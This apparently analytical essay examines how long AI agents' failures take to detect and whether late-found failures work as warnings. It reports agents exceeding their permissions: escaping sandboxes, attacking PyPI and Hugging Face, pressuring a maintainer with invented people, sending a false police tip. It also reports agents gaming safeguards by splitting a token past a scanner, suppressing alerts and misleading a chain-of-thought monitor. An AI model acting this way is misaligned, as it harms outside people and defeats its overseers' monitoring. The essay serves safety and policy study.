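The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its incident much faster. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

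The actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and ended every run within an hour of the alert. The public heard about the actions ten days after the first one, on 4 August, the date given in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

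AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so internet use alone was not suspicious. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran, and the alert came from general security monitoring because this agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, which hosted the project. A more discreet agent might have carried on for longer. But the same model had attacked PyPI without anyone noticing until Anthropic searched its records. The big difference in AISI's case was that an alert reached people who knew what to do with it.

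Fast monitoring doesn't guarantee fast correction. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training found a way past the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mediafax reported that monitoring flagged it about 15 minutes later and a person began reviewing the case three minutes after that, but the run went on for about two and a half hours.

OpenAI then found that other agents had got out by the same route, and that its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of these cases. In some cases, an agent's failure to obtain the information it was looking for had counted as a sign that it had not got out. A faster alert would not have corrected this mistake in interpretation.

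### What did the searches of old logs find?

In its first search, Anthropic missed a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have had internet access. The company found them in August, while assembling material for METR's independent investigation, and discovered the January breach among them. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported it in September.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent. Claude reviewed those, a task that would have taken one person about 380 years at five minutes per transcript and 2,000 hours a year. The search found the four known breaches again and nothing else as severe.

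Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip on 28 September, and on 9 October it disclosed several other kinds of incident, AFP reported. Claude had exploited basic coding flaws, submitted forms on websites, avoided requirements for tokens or fees, and used shortened web addresses to get round other limits. The incidents affected organisations including the White House. Anthropic considered them significantly less severe than the breaches, so they don't contradict the earlier clean result, but they show that such a result covers only the kind of incident searched for. The company switched off internet access in all its internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

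A model that reviews transcripts can also be misled by them. Anthropic tested new monitors that read an agent's chain of thought after a run, and found that they would have missed the attack on PyPI. Mythos 5's reasoning included an argument that the internet it could see was simulated, and the monitor accepted it. Anthropic's monitors that block actions as they happen did reliably catch such behaviour in tests.

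Anthropic had accepted much the same argument on 30 July, when it described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models seemed to believe that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that claim in its later assessment, after researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the attack and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic judged that the model had acted recklessly and that its reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let it continue.

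The company knew in July that something had gone wrong, but didn't work out what it was until about September. An engineer who believed the first diagnosis would have fixed the network settings and left the model unchanged. In a simulated test where the task couldn't be solved within the permitted scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so about 30 per cent of the time, although Anthropic cautions that its test may not predict behaviour in real systems.

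A review of the AISI incident supported the same conclusion. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic reported in October that once the attack had begun, it had been very hard to turn Mythos 5 away from it, even by telling the model that it was dealing with real people.

OpenAI's search is larger and slower, covering roughly 50 petabytes of data, and could take months, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). The company had notified more than 100 organisations by late September. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* lists OpenAI's findings, including agents that bypassed access controls, used exposed login details, or posted material on other people's websites. OpenAI still regarded the Hugging Face attack as the most severe case. OpenAI has not published dates for most of the affected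 organisations, so a typical lag can't be calculated from these notifications.

The public count of losses of control was still rising in November, when California alleged in a lawsuit against OpenAI that there had been more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found (KPBS, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its models and monitoring. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that covertly worked against its developers (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

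Outsiders can sometimes search for agents' mistakes without any internal access. Researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Anyone watching the wiki would have noticed the jump in edits, but hardly anyone was watching such an inactive site.

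### Why honest mistakes are different

In principle, unauthorised actions are easy to search for. A public web address in the log of a sealed test is suspicious whatever the agent was doing, which is how Anthropic could set aside 98 per cent of its transcripts without reading them. An honest mistake in a company's accounts looks like any other entry, so there is no similar marker to search for. This suggests that honest mistakes take longer to detect.

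Detection lags could also be shorter when agents do ordinary jobs. Customers use the work they delegate and complain when it fails, whereas hardly anyone needs the output of a test run once it has been scored. The 54 or 72 days that developers took to find forbidden behaviour in their own tests therefore can't simply be applied to agents' mistakes in ordinary jobs.

An invented example shows how such a mistake might last. An agent keeps the books of a small manufacturer whose financial year ends in December. On 20 January it receives the first monthly invoice, for £3,000, under a new contract for servicing machines. Servicing is an expense, so the whole amount should reduce that year's profit. The agent instead records it as a purchase of equipment, which the company writes off at £50 a month over 60 months. It records the next eleven invoices the same way.

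By the end of December, the books contain £36,000 of equipment that doesn't exist. The agent has written off

£50 × (12 + 11 + … + 1) = £3,900

of this, so the recorded profit is £32,100 too high. In September the owner used the figures to get a bank loan. On 10 March an auditor picks the new equipment from the list of assets and asks to see it, and the owner can produce only a service contract.

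The detection lag is 414 days. If the agent's developer released a model every 66.5 days, the average in the GPT-5.5 example, it would have released six more by then. The developer may not hear about the error even in March, because the owner has no particular reason to report it.

### Four ways for a mistake to last

Nothing had tested the January entry before the audit. The supplier got its money, the bank statement matched the books, and the accounting software accepted the entry. Much delegated work gets its real test later. A backup routine is tested when a disk fails, and a contract is tested when the parties fall out. The detection lag then depends on when the test comes, and closer attention in the meantime may not shorten it. Someone who asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe can judge the result that evening. As agents become able to do longer jobs, people will probably give them more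 work that can't be judged so soon. Sometimes people can run the test early, for instance by restoring a backup the day after the agent sets it up.

Meanwhile, later work builds on the error. This can expose a mistake, as when a program crashes because an earlier part of it produces the wrong kind of data. In the bookkeeping case, it made the mistake harder to notice, because the agent had used January's entry as its pattern for February's and anyone comparing the months would have found them consistent. There was also more to correct as time passed. At the end of January, the owner would have had to correct two entries, the invoice and the first £50 write-off. The auditor finds 90 in the year's accounts alone (12 invoices and 78 monthly write-offs), along with a loan that the bank granted based on the wrong profit.

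A third difficulty is that an agent can produce more than anyone has time to review. Suppose that the company's part-time bookkeeper checks a random 5 per cent of the agent's entries. The chance that at least one of the twelve invoices lands in her sample is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46 per cent

But an engineering firm's invoice under "equipment" looks plausible. If she would notice the mistake only one time in four, the chance that she catches it during the year is

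1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.25)¹² ≈ 14 per cent

If the agent's workload doubles and her hours stay the same, she can check only 2.5 per cent of the entries, and the chance drops to 7 per cent even though nobody has become more careless.

Finally, each step can look acceptable alone. Mythos 5 needed a PyPI account to publish its package. The account required an email address, and to get one it looked for a phone number. Programmers open accounts and publish packages every day, so the sequence is alarming only to someone who knows what the package was for. Similarly, a single £3,000 equipment purchase in the company's accounts is unremarkable, but hardly any company buys a machine from the same supplier at the same price on the 20th of every month. A reviewer who saw all twelve entries together might well ask about them.

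This is the case for trajectory monitoring, which means reviewing an agent's whole sequence of actions rather than each action separately. But seeing more of the sequence does not always help. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions from the PyPI attack, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely than the original agent to recognise that the system was real. The original had spent hours accumulating reasons to think otherwise, and a reviewer who reads those reasons may be persuaded by them too. It seems sensible to have one reviewer read the full record and another see the actions without the agent's explanations.

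All four mechanisms also apply to people. A human bookkeeper could have misfiled the same invoice, and the auditor would have found it on the same day. But agents do a larger volume of work, and copies of one model may make the same mistake for thousands of companies at once.

Having thousands of customers could also shorten the lag, because some companies end their financial year in January. If one of them had the same kind of contract and its auditor also came on 10 March of the first year, the mistake could surface after 49 days instead of 414. It would be harder to spot, since the accounts would contain one wrong invoice instead of twelve, and the other customers would benefit only if somebody told the developer. But a developer that collected such reports could learn of the error a year before most of its customers did.

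### Following work after someone has accepted it

Users' posts can provide evidence from everyday use. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, collected more than 183,000 transcripts that people had shared on X and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. The incidents involved scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the people in charge did not intend, or related behaviour such as ignoring instructions. In some, coding agents got round safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work.

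Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. Greater interest in scheming therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole rise, though more people using agents for more work might.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues proposed this method partly because incident databases can take weeks or months to add a case, while a search of public posts could find one within minutes. That would shorten the time between a user noticing a problem and other people hearing about it, but not the time before the user notices. People post about deleted files because they notice the files are gone, whereas the manufacturer in the example had nothing to post about until March of the following year. The 698 incidents mostly involve misbehaviour of some kind, so they too are indirect evidence about honest mistakes.

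To measure how long agents' mistakes go unnoticed, researchers would have to follow delegated work after someone has accepted it. They could take a random sample of changes to a company's software, some written by agents and some by people, and record how long after a reviewer approved each change anyone found a fault in it. They would treat changes with no known fault after six months as censored. They would also have to compare agents and people on similar tasks, since a company may give its agents the easy ones.

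A simple count of faults would favour the agents because their work is newer. Suppose that the volume of accepted agent work doubles every *g* months, and that half of all faults surface within *m* months, with exponential lags as before. The share of the agents' faults that somebody has found so far is then

*g* / (*g* + *m*)

If *g* is 4 and *m* is 6, the share found is 40 per cent. Suppose the company's human programmers make mistakes at the same rate, and these take just as long to surface, but the programmers have done a steady amount of work for ten years. About 93 per cent of their mistakes would have been found. The agents would seem to make fewer than half as many mistakes as the programmers, although the true rates are equal. If the company responded by expanding the agents' work even faster, so that the volume doubled every two months, the share of their mistakes found would fall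 to 25 per cent and the agents would seem even more reliable.

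## Does a failure found late still work as a warning?

A developer can learn from an old failure if it has kept the records. Using an old failure to persuade other people is harder, and sceptics doubt that even a recent one would persuade many.

### Do warning shots change minds?

The hopeful argument in *Preparing for a warning shot* is that a visible failure might make pauses in development or compulsory oversight politically possible. In its account, governments seldom regulate a technical danger that seems abstract and improbable, because politicians find it hard to justify the cost before anything has gone wrong. After a visible failure, campaigners can ask officials to respond to something that has happened instead of a forecast, and many more people can follow that argument. The essay accepts that people could also draw the wrong lesson, so it recommends deciding in advance how to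 respond to particular kinds of failure, before panic and self-interest set in.

Some people have suggested that they are waiting for such evidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once said that governments might eventually need to do much more, but only if there were stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

Gwern thinks demands for a warning shot are circular. Someone who demands a warning shot is asking for an event that will convince them, but no event is guaranteed to do so. A near miss is especially easy to dismiss because nothing terrible happened. Gwern's example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. People laughed because the chatbot couldn't carry out its threats. Microsoft kept patching it, and people got used to it.

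Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, objects to waiting for a warning shot. She finds it callous to hope for a disaster, and she thinks one would persuade only people who already knew enough to see what it meant. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive care equipment and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that this would minimise costs and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, many people have settled on another explanation or lost interest, and some of those who accept the truth start a debate about end-of-life care.

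In Elmore's example, everybody knows about the deaths almost at once, but the cause is identified late, and that delay is enough to keep the deaths from working as a warning. Elmore's own warning shot was harmless. She knew enough about linguistics to be astonished when ChatGPT held a conversation, and within months she had left her job and founded PauseAI US.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that even a clear warning would produce a sensible response. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any AI disaster people survive will probably involve a system much weaker than a superintelligence. For example, if a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, AI companies might say they had to hurry to build better defences.

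Their historical example is COVID-19. Biosecurity experts had worried for years about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The pandemic then killed millions of people, and nobody could rule out a laboratory leak as its source. Yet in August 2025 such experiments were still largely unrestricted around the world. A note on the same page weakens the example a little, because it says that the US government seemed inclined to stop funding the experiments, which would be a slow and partial response.

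Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example of a shock that did change policy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. So people who are hopeful about warning shots and people who are sceptical of them agree that people have to prepare before one happens, but they disagree about how much the warning shot would add.

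### What a delay takes away

By the time Anthropic disclosed the January breach in September, it had released stronger models than the one responsible, so people could dismiss the breach as a fault in an old product. A developer can answer that objection by testing its current models for the same behaviour. Anthropic did this after the attack on PyPI and found that its newer models still took severely harmful actions, though less often, so the old failure was also evidence about current models.

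The cause also becomes harder to establish because evidence can disappear, as the agents' first message board did during OpenAI's July repairs. And a mistaken first explanation can outlast its correction. Anthropic called its breaches mainly operational on 30 July, when the subject was widely covered in the news, and withdrew that description only later. Anyone who stopped following the story in August would remember the milder explanation, much as people did in Elmore's hospital example.

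Yudkowsky and Soares think that AI developers would struggle to find the cause of a failure even with fresh evidence. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI developers can't find the equivalent of that wire inside a trained model, so developers retrain the model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. But AI investigators have an advantage over NASA's because they can rerun a model from the middle of an incident with one detail changed, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They can do this even months later if the developer has kept the transcripts and the right version of the model.

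A developer that discovers its own failure late can announce the failure and the repair together, which leaves outsiders with little to demand. Outsiders may also have to accept the repair without being able to verify it. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

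The people affected by a failure may not know of anything to report. Claude sent Philadelphia's police its false murder tip on 18 July, three days before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. If the police had complained that week about an AI system interfering in a murder case, the story would probably have been widely reported. Instead, Anthropic told the public about the tip 83 days after Claude sent it, along with a batch of other incidents. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes a similar case in which OpenAI's agents found developer keys for data held by the US Department of Education. The department said it had found no evidence of any impact on its website or databases, and officials who can find no trace of an intrusion are unlikely to campaign for new laws because of it.

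Hugging Face was in a much stronger position because it had detected the attack itself. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. It told the public five days before OpenAI did, so OpenAI had no chance to present the attack as a problem it had found and fixed.

### When a late search finds many failures

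A late search can also strengthen a warning by revealing many cases at once. The attack on Hugging Face seemed to be an isolated event for a few days, according to *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), an essay on why the attack got so much attention. Then Anthropic disclosed three breaches of its own. If those had come out one at a time during the spring, people could have dismissed each as a freak accident.

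A batch of failures adds more evidence when the cases are independent. If a sceptic doubles her odds that AI agents are generally hard to contain each time she hears of an unrelated escape, eight escapes would multiply her odds by 256. But the breaches by agents from Anthropic, Google and Meta, which hit at least eight organisations, all happened in tests involving the same contractor. If one faulty setup let the agents out every time, the eight breaches provide little more evidence about containment than one would. They are better evidence about the models, since agents from all three developers broke into real organisations once they had a connection.

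A pattern of failures can also reassure people. OpenAI replied to California's lawsuit that every major laboratory has the same problem. That makes the problem sound bigger but OpenAI sound less reckless, and it may encourage people to get used to escapes as they got used to Sydney.

Failures can serve as a warning only to people who hear about them. *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. If those figures are right, about two thirds of the incidents had not served as a warning to anyone outside the company, and only an official investigation revealed the gap.

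### Why did the July attack get through?

*What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists earlier incidents that could have had the same effect but didn't. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state hacking group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work in several successful operations. Over the following three months, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview had escaped from its test environment and posted on public web pages without being instructed to. Congress responded to the Chinese operation with a hearing that also covered quantum and cloud computing. The other two cases drew little reaction from officials or the press.

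The essay suggests that much of the difference was due to presentation. The AI companies themselves stressed that the summer's incidents mattered, whereas Anthropic had buried the Mythos escape in a 244-page document. Presentation can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also drew attention to the Chinese operation, which made front pages, yet the sense of urgency was gone within a month. The July attack also made a better story because the victim gave its own account and there was no human attacker to blame.

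Early disclosure isn't sufficient, since Anthropic disclosed the Mythos escape when it announced the model and hardly anyone reacted. But the incident with the largest effect was also among the quickest to become public, with OpenAI's admission coming ten days after the attack began. The failures that took months to find mattered mainly because people were already paying attention, and Anthropic's came to light only because of the July attack. A single episode is too little to derive a rule from, but it suggests that a late discovery works better as confirmation than as a first warning.

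OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the company and the world. So did many others, including a policy researcher quoted by Common Dreams, but they drew different lessons from it. Within a week of OpenAI's disclosure, dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to develop open-source AI tools for cyber defence, and many of them had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weights models. Safety advocates worried about these models because people can sometimes strip out their safeguards, as Perrigo (2026) explains in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. Altman spent that week in Washington pushing for a fast rollout of OpenAI's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

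Others thought the talk of rogue AI missed the point. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argued that self-serving hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. Cris Thomas, a security specialist, told Infosecurity Magazine that people had designed the experiment, lowered the guardrails and let it keep running after the warning signs appeared. In December, an Atlanta Journal-Constitution columnist with a software background wrote that the attack had violated what they once considered basic assumptions. The column, *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026), still rejected many doom scenarios and asked governments to help workers whose jobs AI might take.

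Gwern's claim that a warning shot is a conclusion people draw from an event is convincing here. A shock can also push a country to go faster. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 alarmed Americans who had paid little attention to earlier Soviet advances. Within a year, Congress put large sums into education to help the United States catch up.

Yet by late September Altman and Amodei had called for a slowdown, Condon reported. The incidents probably played a part, but the growing abilities of their companies' newest models may have mattered as much.

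### What had changed by December?

Several of the responses had begun before the attack, and they addressed different faults.

| Response | What prompted it | What it could fix |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training of models meant for release, summer | The attack; OpenAI was also preparing for GPT-6 Astra's capabilities | Weak containment |
| OpenAI monitors agents' reasoning during tests | Existing monitoring, extended after the attack | Slow detection |
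| OpenAI sets rules for stopping a run | The attack | Alerts that nobody acts on |
| OpenAI trains agents to stop when a task is impossible | Existing alignment work, sped up after the attack | The models' own tendencies |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September | Another agent's escape | Weak containment |
| US government sets up voluntary reviews before public release | A presidential order in June, before the attack | Risks in released models |
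| Six companies sign the White House accord, September | Rising concern about AI safety | All of these, if companies comply |
| California sues OpenAI, November | The attack | Weak containment and monitoring, if the court orders changes |

In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's July disclosure "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He had a point about July. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman dodged journalists' questions and that the company promised a technical report without saying when. But the changes announced in August went well beyond publicity.

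The new rules for responders come closest to correcting the mistake of 27 June. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. That would probably have stopped the June run if somebody had classed the alert as severe.

The attack showed OpenAI where an existing safeguard was missing. The company already monitored the reasoning of agents in many of its main training runs and in most of its internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the attack. It now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

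OpenAI's September pause is useful for comparing early and late discovery. Condon reported that OpenAI decided to pause training hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. OpenAI said instead that it paused because a research model had reached the internet that month. It also said that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start of the pause on 20 September, the day the model reached the internet.

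OpenAI stopped the training after the failure that monitoring had flagged within minutes, while the failures from the summer led to notices to the agencies concerned. Severity may explain some of the difference, since the agents on the government websites had obtained only public information. But early discovery also allowed OpenAI to intervene, because the model that escaped in September was still in training, whereas the work on the government websites was long over.

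During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research systems. The agents found ways out of their sandboxes and onto the internet, and the company patched the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. These fixes improved containment but did not change what a model would try to do if it got out.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not stay within its authorisation. This is the best evidence that the fault itself, and not only the bad publicity, affected a release, though it is unclear whether OpenAI would have done the same without the summer's incidents. Monitoring also remained a weakness. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

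Governments took longer to act, and not all of their actions were responses to the attack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Florida had sued OpenAI in June over harm to ChatGPT's users. On 3 August, the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked Altman for a briefing, and fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its data. The Iowa Attorney General joined them in saying that the company's inability or unwillingness to ensure safety was an imminent risk to their states.

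The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is also investigating several AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) links the increased pressure from federal agencies to the breaches, but Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. California's lawsuit is more clearly a response to the attack, which is at the centre of the complaint. The state is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, which would be the first compulsory correction to result from the episode.

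The White House accord comes closest to the national response that the hopeful view predicts. The signatories agreed to have internal controls, a team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to review the audits. The controls are supposed to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to systems, so the accord is aimed at the right fault. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that it is voluntary and one page long. Baker Botts adds that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and that President Trump called it "morally binding". He had said a few days earlier that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

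The value of the audits will depend on the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them, though her firm sells accredited AI assurance and so has an interest in the answer. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The earlier deadline falls 163 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Since that admission, OpenAI has released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

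## What is the case for releasing step by step even when detection is slow?

OpenAI kept releasing models after the attack on Hugging Face, and defenders of iterative deployment have a serious argument for doing so even if developers are slow to find failures. They can argue that some failures appear only in use, so a developer that holds a model back delays finding them while it goes on building stronger models.

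### What waiting costs

Tests cover a limited number of situations. Suppose a model does something harmful in one task out of 10,000. Testers who try 1,000 tasks have a chance of

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10 per cent

of seeing it even once. Customers who give the model a million tasks a day will run into it about a hundred times a day. This calculation flatters the testers, because it assumes that their tasks resemble the customers' tasks, and Wentworth's fusion generator is a reminder that they may not.

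Slow detection strengthens this argument in one respect. Suppose a fault takes 90 days of ordinary use to surface, and a developer finishes a model on day 0 and its successor on day 120. If it releases the first model immediately, it learns of the fault on day 90, a month before it finishes the successor. Holding the model back for 60 days would protect the public during that time, which could matter a lot, but if the developer's tests find nothing, it won't learn of the fault until day 150. By then, its own staff may have been using the successor for a month.

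Longer waits also make each release a bigger change. If capability doubles every 120 days, a model released 60 days after the last one is about 1.4 times as capable, and one released after 180 days is about 2.8 times as capable. Small steps don't give the developer any more time, as the delay model showed, but less has changed when something goes wrong, and people outside the company can see what is coming. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, an earlier statement of its policy, says that first-hand experience of the technology helped bring more people into the debate about it.

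*Preparing for a warning shot* and similar essays raise the concern that the public sees too little. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from about June 2026, makes this concern central to its argument against holding models back. It focuses mainly on AI systems that seize power, either for themselves or for a small group of people. In its simplified account, a company first uses a model internally to develop a more capable one. It then releases the more capable model, which takes over if it can and wants to, and otherwise starts work on its own successor. Although the catastrophe happens after a release, safety checks at the time of release may come too late, because the model that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals. By the time the company is deciding whether to release a system that could take over, the system may be able to fake good behaviour or influence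 the decision, and competitors will be pressing the company to go ahead.

On this view, delaying public release does little about the main danger and creates other problems. It widens the gap between what a company has and what everyone else knows about. Outside researchers can't study the best models, and fewer people have the tools to defend themselves.

The author takes two objections seriously. Criminals could use a released model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the author concedes that delay probably helps against misuse in the short term, though perhaps not in the long term. Competitors could also use the model to speed up their own research, which the author thinks may be the biggest downside of releasing it. In the subtitle, the author therefore advises against delaying public deployment "unless you also delay development and internal deployment". If a model can nearly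 or fully automate AI research, the author would prefer the company to release it publicly before using it for that research.

The essay is more convincing about capabilities than about hidden goals. Millions of users will soon find out what a model can do. But if a model can fake good behaviour for its developer's safety team, it can probably fool the public too, in which case release would not shorten the detection lag for the failure the author fears most.

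### OpenAI's long-running model

The best evidence for iterative deployment comes from an internal OpenAI model that the public never used. OpenAI designed it to work on its own for very long periods. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July OpenAI described what happened when a limited number of its staff began using the model.

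In one case, the model took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules require entrants to submit their code on GitHub, and the model followed those rules instead. Its sandbox blocked access to GitHub, so it spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and used it to submit the code. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model.

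Earlier OpenAI models had failed to find a way out and given up on that part of the task. They looked safe because they weren't persistent enough to get into trouble, which shows that a test can miss an existing problem.

In another case, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem, and it tried to get them from the server that scored the answers. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only when the program ran, so the scanner never received the whole token. It told the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

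After withdrawing the model from internal use, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved better in use. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, which earlier models had been bad at. It built a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. It also made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done.

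OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The replays weren't exact, because the model's behaviour varies and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct every detail. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

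Each stage of the loop worked here. A longer round of the old tests would probably not have revealed the problem. The pause also deprived OpenAI's staff of a tool they liked.

The account is still OpenAI's own, and the company didn't say how many sessions it had monitored, how many failures it had found, how large the small set was, or how often the monitor raised false alarms. It also didn't say when the failures began or when it recognized them, so outsiders can't work out the detection lag. Its rating of the missed failures is open to question too. In one, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it was allowed to kill on its machine, and the command had no effect only because it timed out.

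OpenAI published the account on 20 July, the same day its responders connected its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face. It disclosed the intrusion on 21 July in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026). Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the GitHub submission happened at least ten weeks before OpenAI told the public about it. In the meantime, OpenAI celebrated the same model's mathematics without mentioning its behaviour.

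By about 11 May, OpenAI had seen a persistent model break out of a sandbox to finish a task. Two months later, other agents in its cybersecurity tests did the same thing on a much larger scale. The claim that the restored model had behaved well may be true, because those tests used different models with fewer safeguards. If so, OpenAI had improved the safeguards for only one use of one model, and another part of the company kept working without them. The harm from early failures in weaker systems stays small only if the developer applies what it learns to all of its systems.

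Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised OpenAI's pause and candour but doubted its remedy. He thought iterative deployment could work if OpenAI used it to find the underlying problem, but if the company only patched each symptom, it was "sitting on a time bomb". He also noted that the known escapes came to light largely because the models were trying to finish their tasks and report the results. A model that escaped for another reason might not report it, so the escape would be missing from the record.

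Persistence caused trouble again in September. In the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. It would seem fair for Mowshowitz to call this the same problem coming back, and for OpenAI to answer that this time it caught the problem before release, perhaps partly because of what it had learned in the spring.

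### Failures before release

The argument so far compares releasing a model with holding it back, but that comparison doesn't cover most of the known agent failures of 2026. At least six of the ten agent incidents in the earlier table happened in tests or training, as did the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 by six months, its research model would still have taken the same test in July.

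Part of this pattern exists because, after July, the developers searched their own tests and training runs most carefully. The count is therefore weak evidence of how often customers' agents go wrong, but it does show that a company can harm outsiders with a model it has not released.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already explained that testing a product before release makes sense when most of the danger comes from its users, but that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, for example if somebody steals it or an employee misuses it. Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* estimates that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that the Hugging Face attack was like a new aeroplane falling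 out of the sky on a test flight and hitting people who weren't even passengers.

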